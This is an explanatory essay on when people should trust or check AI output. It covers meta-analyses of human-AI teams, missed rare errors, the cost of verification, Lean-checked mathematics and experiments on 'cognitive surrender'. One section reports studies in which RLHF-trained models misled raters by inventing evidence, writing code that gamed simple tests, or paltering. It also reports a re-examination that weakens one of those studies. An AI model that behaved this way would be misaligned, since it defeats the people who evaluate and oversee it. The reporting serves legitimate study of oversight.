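The imaginary pair who scored 77 did better than the person and worse than the AI. Experiments have found the same pattern on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reported 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

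People working with AI outperformed people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, whether people or AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface for both and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying images of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the pooled results do not test it directly.

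The results also differed significantly by type of task. Human-AI combinations showed losses in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which made up about 85% of the data, and an estimated gain of 0.19 in tasks where they created something. That gain could have been due to chance, since it was based on only 34 effect sizes. Few of the AI systems in these experiments were generative, so by 2026 the results were mainly of historical interest.

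In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The confidence intervals of the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the results do not show that combinations have become worse. They do suggest that better AI has not by itself eliminated the shortfall.

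The second result is much less certain than the first, because only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

Unlike the 2024 analysis, the update found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. This does not show that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because if the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more will raise the score. People and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

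An organisation may have good reason to keep people involved even where AI scores higher. A person may have to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, and average accuracy doesn't show who bears the errors. But giving a person the final decision does not automatically make decisions better. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's suggestion that organisations might automate decisions where the AI's confidence is high and have people focus on harder cases. That works only if the AI's confidence is a good sign of its accuracy.

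### Rejecting answers that are right

Underreliance on AI is as much a failure as overreliance, though it gets less attention. A doctor who dismisses a correct cancer warning may do more harm than one who orders an unnecessary scan because of a false one. In the hotel-review task above, the final decision-makers would have gained four percentage points by never overruling the AI.

People sometimes reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a human, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* summarises an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it clearly outperformed people. In another experiment, people judged errors by AI in medical and legal cases more harshly than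 errors by humans.

Losing some confidence in a system after it makes an error is reasonable, particularly for someone who believed it never made any. People go wrong when they give the error too much weight or don't ask how often the alternative is wrong. If a system is right 90% of the time and its user 70% of the time, a user who stops using it after one bad answer will get about 20 more decisions in every 100 wrong.

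People sometimes dislike algorithms, but in some experiments they give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, a preference known as algorithm appreciation. Experienced people can also misjudge when to trust AI. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes work led by Susanne Gaube in which highly experienced users could distrust AI too much, while *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists.

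Underreliance is harder to notice than overreliance. When West Midlands Police relied on a chatbot's answer and cited a football match that never took place, the false claim was in a document that an inspector could examine. If the officers had ignored a correct warning from the chatbot, there might have been no record of it. An organisation that reviews only the AI answers its staff used will miss the correct ones they rejected.

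Checking too much is a milder form of the same failure. If a wrong answer loses €2,000 and 2% of answers are wrong, a user who always runs the €40 check wastes €16 per answer. If checking makes the system too slow to be useful, the user may stop using it and lose the benefit of the right answers.

### Always deferring to a system that is right 99% of the time

Accepting every answer from a system that is right 99% of the time may be the best policy available, but it doesn't meet Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance. They require the person and AI together to outperform either alone, and someone who always defers can never do better than the AI. That person's relative self-reliance is also zero, because they never resist a wrong answer.

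Suppose a person who would be right 90% of the time alone uses a system that is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, they will disagree about 108 times, with the system right in 99 of those cases and the person in 9. Before examining a disagreement, the person should therefore put the odds that the system is right at 11 to 1. Someone who recognised all nine of the system's errors but wrongly overruled it in a tenth of the other 99 cases would do slightly worse than someone who always deferred.

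Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Talone, point out that when to accept an AI's answer depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is always to follow whichever is better on average, the person or the AI. If the errors are systematic, a person may learn where they occur. Guo and colleagues use the policy of always following the better source as their baseline. On their account, people add value to the decision only when they do better than that baseline.

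It is rational to accept an AI's answer without checking when the AI is more reliable than the alternative, the user has no good way to spot its errors, and a check would cost more than it saves. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and a €40 check finds 60% of errors, checking is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about €6,700. Errors on most everyday questions cost far less than that, but an error in a surgeon's choice of dose or a company's large contract could easily cost more. Under the working definition of readiness, a person who always accepts the AI's answer is ready only for tasks where a 1% error rate is acceptable.

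An average accuracy of 99% can also hide a group of questions on which the system is often wrong. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 concern a specialised area. It errs on 40% of the specialised answers and 0.2% of the rest, making about 80 errors in the first group and 20 in the second, for an overall accuracy of 99%. If each error loses €2,000, someone who accepts every answer loses about €200,000. Checking all 10,000 answers would cost €400,000 and prevent only €120,000 of those losses, but checking just the 200 specialised answers would cost €8,000 and prevent €96,000.

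The user has to know where the weak spot is. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, similarly argues that organisations benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that weak spots may be difficult to identify in AI-generated research, where errors can be systematic but unlike those humans make, so reviewers struggle to recognise them. Clusters of errors also matter to anyone who works in the specialised area, for whom the system is right only 60% of the time, whatever its average accuracy.

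It is also hard for a user to know whether the 99% figure is true. They would have to check about 300 answers of the same kind, and find no errors, to be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting 300 answers in a row right. Few individuals will do that, and someone who never checks will not notice if an update makes the system worse. Rational deference therefore depends on someone else measuring the system's error rate, and measuring it again when the system changes.

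### Why people miss rare errors

Even a system that is right 99% of the time is worth checking if an error could cause a large enough loss. But people are worse at finding things that are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rare and nothing else changes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

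Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards became rare.

The main explanation comes from signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can tell targets from non-targets and how much evidence they need before they report one. When targets become rare, people mostly keep their ability to distinguish them but demand more evidence. This is sensible up to a point. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and a proportion *p* of answers are wrong, a person should report an error only when what they see is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. That ratio is 1 when half of the answers are wrong and 99 when 1% are, so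 a reader who faces few errors should let many mildly suspicious statements pass. But if a miss does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, the ratio of 99 falls to about 2, and a reader who still demands 99 will let serious errors through.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation. They asked participants to look for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses of 60 participants, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The experimenters did not control whose mind wandered, so the result is only suggestive. It fits Bainbridge's observation that even motivated operators cannot keep watching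 when very little happens.

If stricter thresholds cause the misses, making the consequences of a miss clear should help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. If wandering attention is the cause, shorter sessions and more varied work may help more.

A lower detection rate also reduces the value of checking. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and, because errors are now rare, reviewers catch 40% of them instead of 60%. If each missed error costs €2,000, the average saving from a check falls from €60 to €8. It would have been €12 if detection had stayed at 60%. Bastani and Cachon describe a related problem for employers. If a reviewer earns a bonus only for errors caught, and each check takes effort worth €4, the bonus must exceed about €133 per error to make checking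 worthwhile at a 5% error rate and 60% detection. At a 1% error rate, it must exceed about €667, even if the reviewer stays equally alert. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who had a better AI put less effort into each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly.

It is uncertain how far the visual-search results apply to reading. A reader who doubts a claim can look it up, while a baggage screener has to decide from the image. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made people more cautious about reporting a target only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom learn whether an answer was right, so rarity might affect them less, although Dewis and colleagues found the effect without giving feedback.

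*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people reviewing the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. With a standard display that listed each step, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Saving time is useful, but the extra confidence is a drawback because it may lead people to stop checking while about as many errors get through.

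## Having the knowledge to find an error

A reviewer who is alert and has plenty of time will still miss an error in a subject she doesn't understand. For some kinds of output, though, optimists have a good argument that she doesn't need to be able to do the work herself, because judging an answer is easier than producing one. Most people can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. Whether the argument holds depends on what the reviewer knows and what evidence she can get.

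### Is checking easier than producing?

Computer science has the clearest cases. Suppose a network has 30 points and 60 links, and someone wants to colour each point red, green or blue so that no link joins two points of the same colour. There are about 206 trillion ways to colour the points. To check a proposed colouring, a person only has to look at each of the 60 links once. Computer scientists call problems of this type NP-complete. People can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. (Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.)

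*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that solves mazes. A person can trace a highlighted path to the exit far faster than they could find one. But the advantage depends on the AI's answer. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the person can tell that the path is wrong, but not whether the maze has another way out. If the AI answers that there is no way out, there is no path to trace.

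Few everyday outputs are as tidy as a maze. The table compares five of them.

| Output | What the checker must know | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crossword entry | The language and how clues work | Crossing letters, a dictionary, the published solution |
| Program with tests | What the program should do in unusual cases | The results of running it |
| Summary of a contract | Which clauses matter to the person signing | The contract |
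| Medical recommendation | The patient's history and the alternatives | Examinations, research on other patients and, later, the outcome |
| Long mathematical proof | The field, often at research level | The results it cites and, sometimes, a version that a computer can check |

A crossword entry is easy to check because the crossing letters come from other clues, and a wrong word will rarely fit them all. Running a program also gives quick evidence, but only about the inputs somebody tries. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It will pass tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but be wrong about 2100. To choose a test that exposes the mistake, the checker must already know that most century years are not leap years.

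The surgeon has all the evidence she needs to check the summary of her employment contract. She can check any one sentence of the summary in a minute or two, but she would have to read the whole contract to find an omission.

Evidence of whether a medical recommendation was right may come late and reveal little. A patient who follows advice to rest and then recovers doesn't know whether resting helped or the illness would have passed anyway. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients can make a better guess.

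A specialist may take years to find a proof and weeks to check it, but a reader outside the field can do neither. The claim that checking is easier than producing usually compares the two tasks for the same person. When an AI model produces the output, what matters is whether the person who receives it can check it at all.

### What goes into the cost of a check

Whether a check is worth making depends partly on how much it requires of the checker. Most obviously, the checker needs subject knowledge. They also need access to sources. A fixture list is free, but a legal database may require a subscription, and only a patient's own doctors may have the full medical record. Checking also takes time, and the checker has to keep track of which statements rest on evidence.

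Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that the length of an answer is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A brief reply may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may need very little checking. The same claim may take an expert minutes to check and a novice days. Better models can help with checking, but they can also produce more interconnected material and lead researchers into fields they know less well.

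Keeping track of where statements came from gets harder as a conversation with an AI goes on. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, even experienced researchers can forget which statements came from evidence, which the AI suggested, and which somebody introduced only to keep the conversation moving. When they check later, they may struggle to reconstruct their earlier assumptions.

AI models' answers often give people little help in finding errors. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people use five-point scales to rate 240 model responses to prompts about maritime and military decisions. Average ratings for plausibility and for how readily someone could act on the advice fell between 3.4 and 4.2, but the average for how clearly a response conveyed its assumptions, sources or reasoning was only 2.43. These are early results about impressions, and the raters agreed only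 weakly. Their agreement on the clarity of assumptions, sources or reasoning was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes the averages less reliable, but it also suggests that people find it hard to tell what an answer is based on.

Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" to mean the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on something. The debt begins only when someone bases a later claim or decision on an unchecked idea. Suppose a council officer asks a chatbot how many households in a district have no car. While she is only exploring ideas, a wrong figure does no harm. Once she has planned a bus timetable around it, and a colleague has used the timetable in a grant application, correcting the figure means redoing both.

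One proposal is for research teams to keep a map of their questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The map would record whether each item came from a person or an AI system and whether anyone had checked it. At certain points, called decision gates, a named person would have to either make sure the outstanding checks were done or explicitly accept the risk. If someone later revised an assumption, everything that depended on it would go back for review.

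Celik and Al-Hashimi offer the map as a framework and do not report a trial of it. They call for studies that compare it with ordinary AI-assisted work and count the time it takes to maintain. They also warn that a polished diagram could make a weak argument look more authoritative, and that a recorded check might have been superficial. Their proposal seems a sensible way to keep track. It would help less if a team has nobody qualified to make the checks, though it would show them that they need to find someone.

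### What the model knows and what its users get from it

Users need knowledge even before the model answers, because they decide what to tell it. A trial led from the University of Oxford shows how much can be lost at this stage. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use their usual sources.

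The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the control group.

People who used a model did at least 60 percentage points worse at naming conditions than the model did alone. The gap was about 12 points for choosing an action, partly because the models themselves were not very good at it.

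The conversations point to several causes. Users often left out details that mattered. The models often mentioned a relevant condition alongside wrong ones, and users did not reliably pick out the right one. In one pair of conversations, two people described much the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The first person would have had no way of knowing that a slightly different description would have produced the opposite answer.

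When researchers test a model on a written case, a doctor has already chosen which facts to include. A patient with a headache may not mention that the pain came on suddenly, because they don't know that it matters. Teaching the patient to be sceptical of the model's answer would not supply the missing fact, but a model that asked the right questions might obtain it.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to. The three models date from 2024, so the trial cannot show how far newer ones have closed the gap. The trial's method remains useful because it tested the model alone and people using the model on the same cases. A developer who reports only how the model performs alone has not shown that the public will benefit.

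### Training a model to win approval

Errors may also become harder to find if developers train models to please the people who rate their output. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the raters' scores and developers adjust the first model to get high predicted scores. If raters miss certain errors, the training doesn't penalize those errors and may even encourage them.

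Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run it. The study took 150 hours of human work.

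After the training, the raters approved more of the models' output, but the models were correct only slightly more often. The second and third columns of figures below show the raters' judgement before and after the training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong output that raters accepted |
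|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, since there were only two options. The raters had not reduced their effort. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on each one after the training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

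The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. In a pilot of the programming task, Wen and colleagues had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After this training, some of its wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first. The new programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

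A later re-examination has seriously weakened the study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut off the stories after about 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to assess the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model that predicted the ratings was given no story at all. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the scoring could reward its arguments only for sounding correct.

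Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training setups with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw it gain reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the misleading pattern did not return. The cuts evidently do not explain all of the original result. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluation is limited too. However, the published paper does not mention this limit, and a developer would normally try to avoid it.

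Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they still consider the general risk plausible. Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training made the models misleading. It does less to weaken the finding that raters accepted around two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, even though they had the passages. Some of that failure was due to lack of time, since a passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read and the raters had three minutes.

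*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support for the risk. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase over the baseline. In a simulated marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These counts do not measure how many readers would have noticed the misleading language.

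### When an explanation helps

A reader who cannot judge an answer can ask the model to explain it, but explanations have mostly had disappointing results in experiments. The highlighted words in fake hotel reviews, for example, made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer.

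Suppose an AI system labels a film review as negative and highlights the words "slow" and "predictable". The highlights may accurately show which words influenced the system, but the reader still has to decide whether the review is negative. Highlights that match her intuition may strengthen a mistaken belief, and if they don't match, she may find it easier to explain the difference away.

A person can check an AI's solution to a maze by tracing the path it highlights. Suppose she needs ten minutes to solve a maze and 30 seconds to trace a path, and the AI highlights a valid path in 70 of 100 solvable mazes. Tracing all 100 paths takes 50 minutes, and solving the other 30 mazes by hand takes 300. She finishes in 350 minutes instead of 1,000, without having to accept any of the AI's mistakes. This would work even if she were better at solving mazes than the AI.

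Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24. In those three, the person and the AI also did better together when the person saw only the AI's answers and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

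The results were already published when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so an explanation that had helped may have been more likely to look verifiable to them. A better test would have people classify new explanations before anyone ran the experiment. The tasks in the successful group also differ from the rest in other ways. They include trivia questions and mazes, but not sepsis treatment or predictions of reoffending.

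In those harder tasks, there may be no explanation that allows a quick check. A doctor can confirm that a patient has the low blood pressure an AI system cites in support of a treatment, but this doesn't show that the treatment is best, because she can't see what would happen under the alternatives. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and it depends on the person as well as the task.

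For chatbot users, the most useful explanation is often a quotation from a trusted source with a link to the page. Fok and Weld describe answering factual questions from such sources as a rare case where a highlighted passage lets people check the answer. References to numbered clauses would also help the surgeon check each sentence of her summary, but they wouldn't help her find a clause that the summary left out.

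### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

When an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, the company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. An expert who could check one manuscript per working week would need about 15 years to check them all.

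The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. This is an example of verification debt, since all three papers depended on one unchecked step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but this counts only problems that somebody had found.

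Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that have no Lean version.

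A successful Lean check shows that a statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident it sounds. Raters in Wen's study often accepted plausible but wrong arguments, whereas Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign if the sign mattered. A sceptical reader can then check whether the formal statement means what it should, which is a much shorter task than checking a thousand pages of reasoning.

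Answering that question still requires a person who knows both the mathematics and the language. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgot this could write a formal statement that looks like a familiar theorem but means something else, and Lean would correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. Celik and Al-Hashimi make the same point about the solution OpenAI released in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

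The Navier–Stokes proof also showed that the argument people read may not be the one the computer checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code line by line. At one step involving the fluid's pressure, the paper separates out the fourth power of a function and relies on a published result. The Lean proof separates out the second power and does not need that result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, believes the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a mathematician who reads the paper is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

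Formal checking can also take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep result instead of proving it. Lean's standard library didn't yet include that result, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles. This may be one reason some proofs reach readers without a Lean version, although the work should decrease as the library grows.

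People may learn little even from a correct proof of the right statement. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked a new era for mathematics. They may all be right, since a collection this large can contain important results in unreadable papers. Mathematicians also have to decide which results matter and what else follows from them, which Lean does not do for them.

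Outsiders cannot do any of this if they cannot see the work. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until the proof is public, even the best-qualified mathematician outside the committee has to take the claim on trust, like any member of the public.

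### Asking another model to find the errors

Few fields have anything like Lean, so developers have tried using AI models to criticise the output of other models. A good critique helps in the same way as the path through a maze. If it points out that a program fails when its input is an empty list, a programmer can run that case in seconds, though she might never have thought of it herself. A critique of a contract summary could similarly direct the surgeon to the missing clause. In both cases, the person still has to judge whether there is an error.

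A critic helps most when it finds a possible error, because the user then has a specific claim to check. If it finds nothing, the user must trust that it would have detected an error. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and the critic never raises a false alarm. If it detects 80% of errors, an answer that it passes has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If it detects only 20%, the chance is about 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% without a critic.

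An AI critic may well miss the most important errors if it learned from much the same text as the model it is checking. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that agreement among several AI systems is not independent evidence when they rely on the same sources, methods or earlier outputs. For example, three chatbots may all repeat a false claim from the same web page. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance for evaluators had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A user who knows only that a critic found no errors cannot tell whether it catches 80% of errors or 20%. To find out, someone has to plant errors of the relevant kind and count how many the critic finds.

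## Making the effort to check, and recognising what one does not know

A person who has the knowledge, sources and time to check an answer may still accept it unchecked. Checking takes effort, and people tend to do it only when they doubt the answer or notice that they don't know enough to judge it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that people are less likely to do either when they have an AI's answer available, though the results support a narrower conclusion than the researchers' language implies.

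### Offloading, automation bias and surrender

People have long used tools to save mental effort. The psychologists Risko and Gilbert described this in 2016 as cognitive offloading. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gives the simple example of writing something down instead of keeping it in mind. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes offloading as handing over a narrow job, such as arithmetic, while keeping control of the reasoning. Whether people offload depends on how much effort the tool seems likely to save and on how confident they are in their own ability.

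Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, write in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that generative AI has made "cognitive surrender" possible. They use the term to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

Suppose a café owner is deciding whether to take out a loan. If she uses a calculator to work out the largest repayment she can afford, she is offloading, because she has still decided what matters. If she pastes the offer into a chatbot, asks whether to sign and adopts its "yes" as her own opinion, she has surrendered, because she has left that judgement to the chatbot.

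Automation bias differs from both because it means trusting a machine's output despite information that contradicts it. Suppose the calculator shows a monthly repayment larger than the whole loan. If she notices and re-enters the figures, she is offloading without automation bias. She shows automation bias as well as offloading if she believes the display even though the lender's letter in front of her contradicts it.

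She can also show automation bias without surrendering. The chatbot might say the interest rate is fixed when the contract allows it to change. She might worry about the conflict for an hour and then decide that the chatbot must understand contracts better than she does. She would have thought hard but given the chatbot's answer too much weight. If the chatbot's "yes" is right and nothing contradicts it, accepting it without thought is surrender but not automation bias, because there was no contrary information to ignore.

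Surrender is therefore defined by what happens in someone's mind. Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3 to a popular theory that divides thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). People who offload work to an AI keep deliberating while it helps, whereas people who surrender do not deliberate. Shaw and Nave do not regard surrender as always irrational, since deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Surrender is also hard to observe, because the café owner's signature on the loan would look the same whether or not she had surrendered.

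### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

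In the first experiment, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory. For 238 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. These participants could choose whether to consult it, and did so on just over half of the puzzles.

People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time.

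People with the chatbot were on average about 12 points more confident than people working alone (77.0% compared with 65.3%), but only about 5 points more accurate. They got about 51% of the puzzles right, since the chatbot was right about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

Even this unreliable chatbot helped on average. If people behaved the same way however accurate the chatbot was, access to it would raise their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 67% of the puzzles correctly. The experiment is therefore no reason to avoid chatbots for such puzzles, but it shows that people often failed to notice when the chatbot was wrong.

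A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when the chatbot was right was 71.3% with the limit and 80.0% without it. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 12.1% with the limit and 20.4% without it. People with the time limit and a correct chatbot were therefore more accurate than people with no time limit and no chatbot.

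The time limit seems to have reduced people's ability to correct the chatbot more than it increased their deference to it. Across the pooled experiments, the limit cut the share of wrong advice that people successfully corrected by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. A rise in failed corrections, in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but did not find the right one, accounted for about 8 of those points.

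The third experiment tested whether people would take more care if they had a reason to. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 were shown after each puzzle whether they had been right, and each right answer earned them 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery. The others received no bonus and no feedback. The table compares both groups with the first experiment. Its last two columns cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

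| Group | Right alone | Right when AI right | Right when AI wrong | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

With the bonus and feedback, people became better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected wrong advice more than twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often.

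But wrong advice still lowered scores substantially. People with the bonus and feedback scored 64.2% on a puzzle without the chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a drop of about 19 points. In the group without either, the drop was about 12 points. Each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, so these differences are uncertain. Because the same people received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. This matters in practice because an employer can pay for accuracy more easily than it can provide feedback on every answer.

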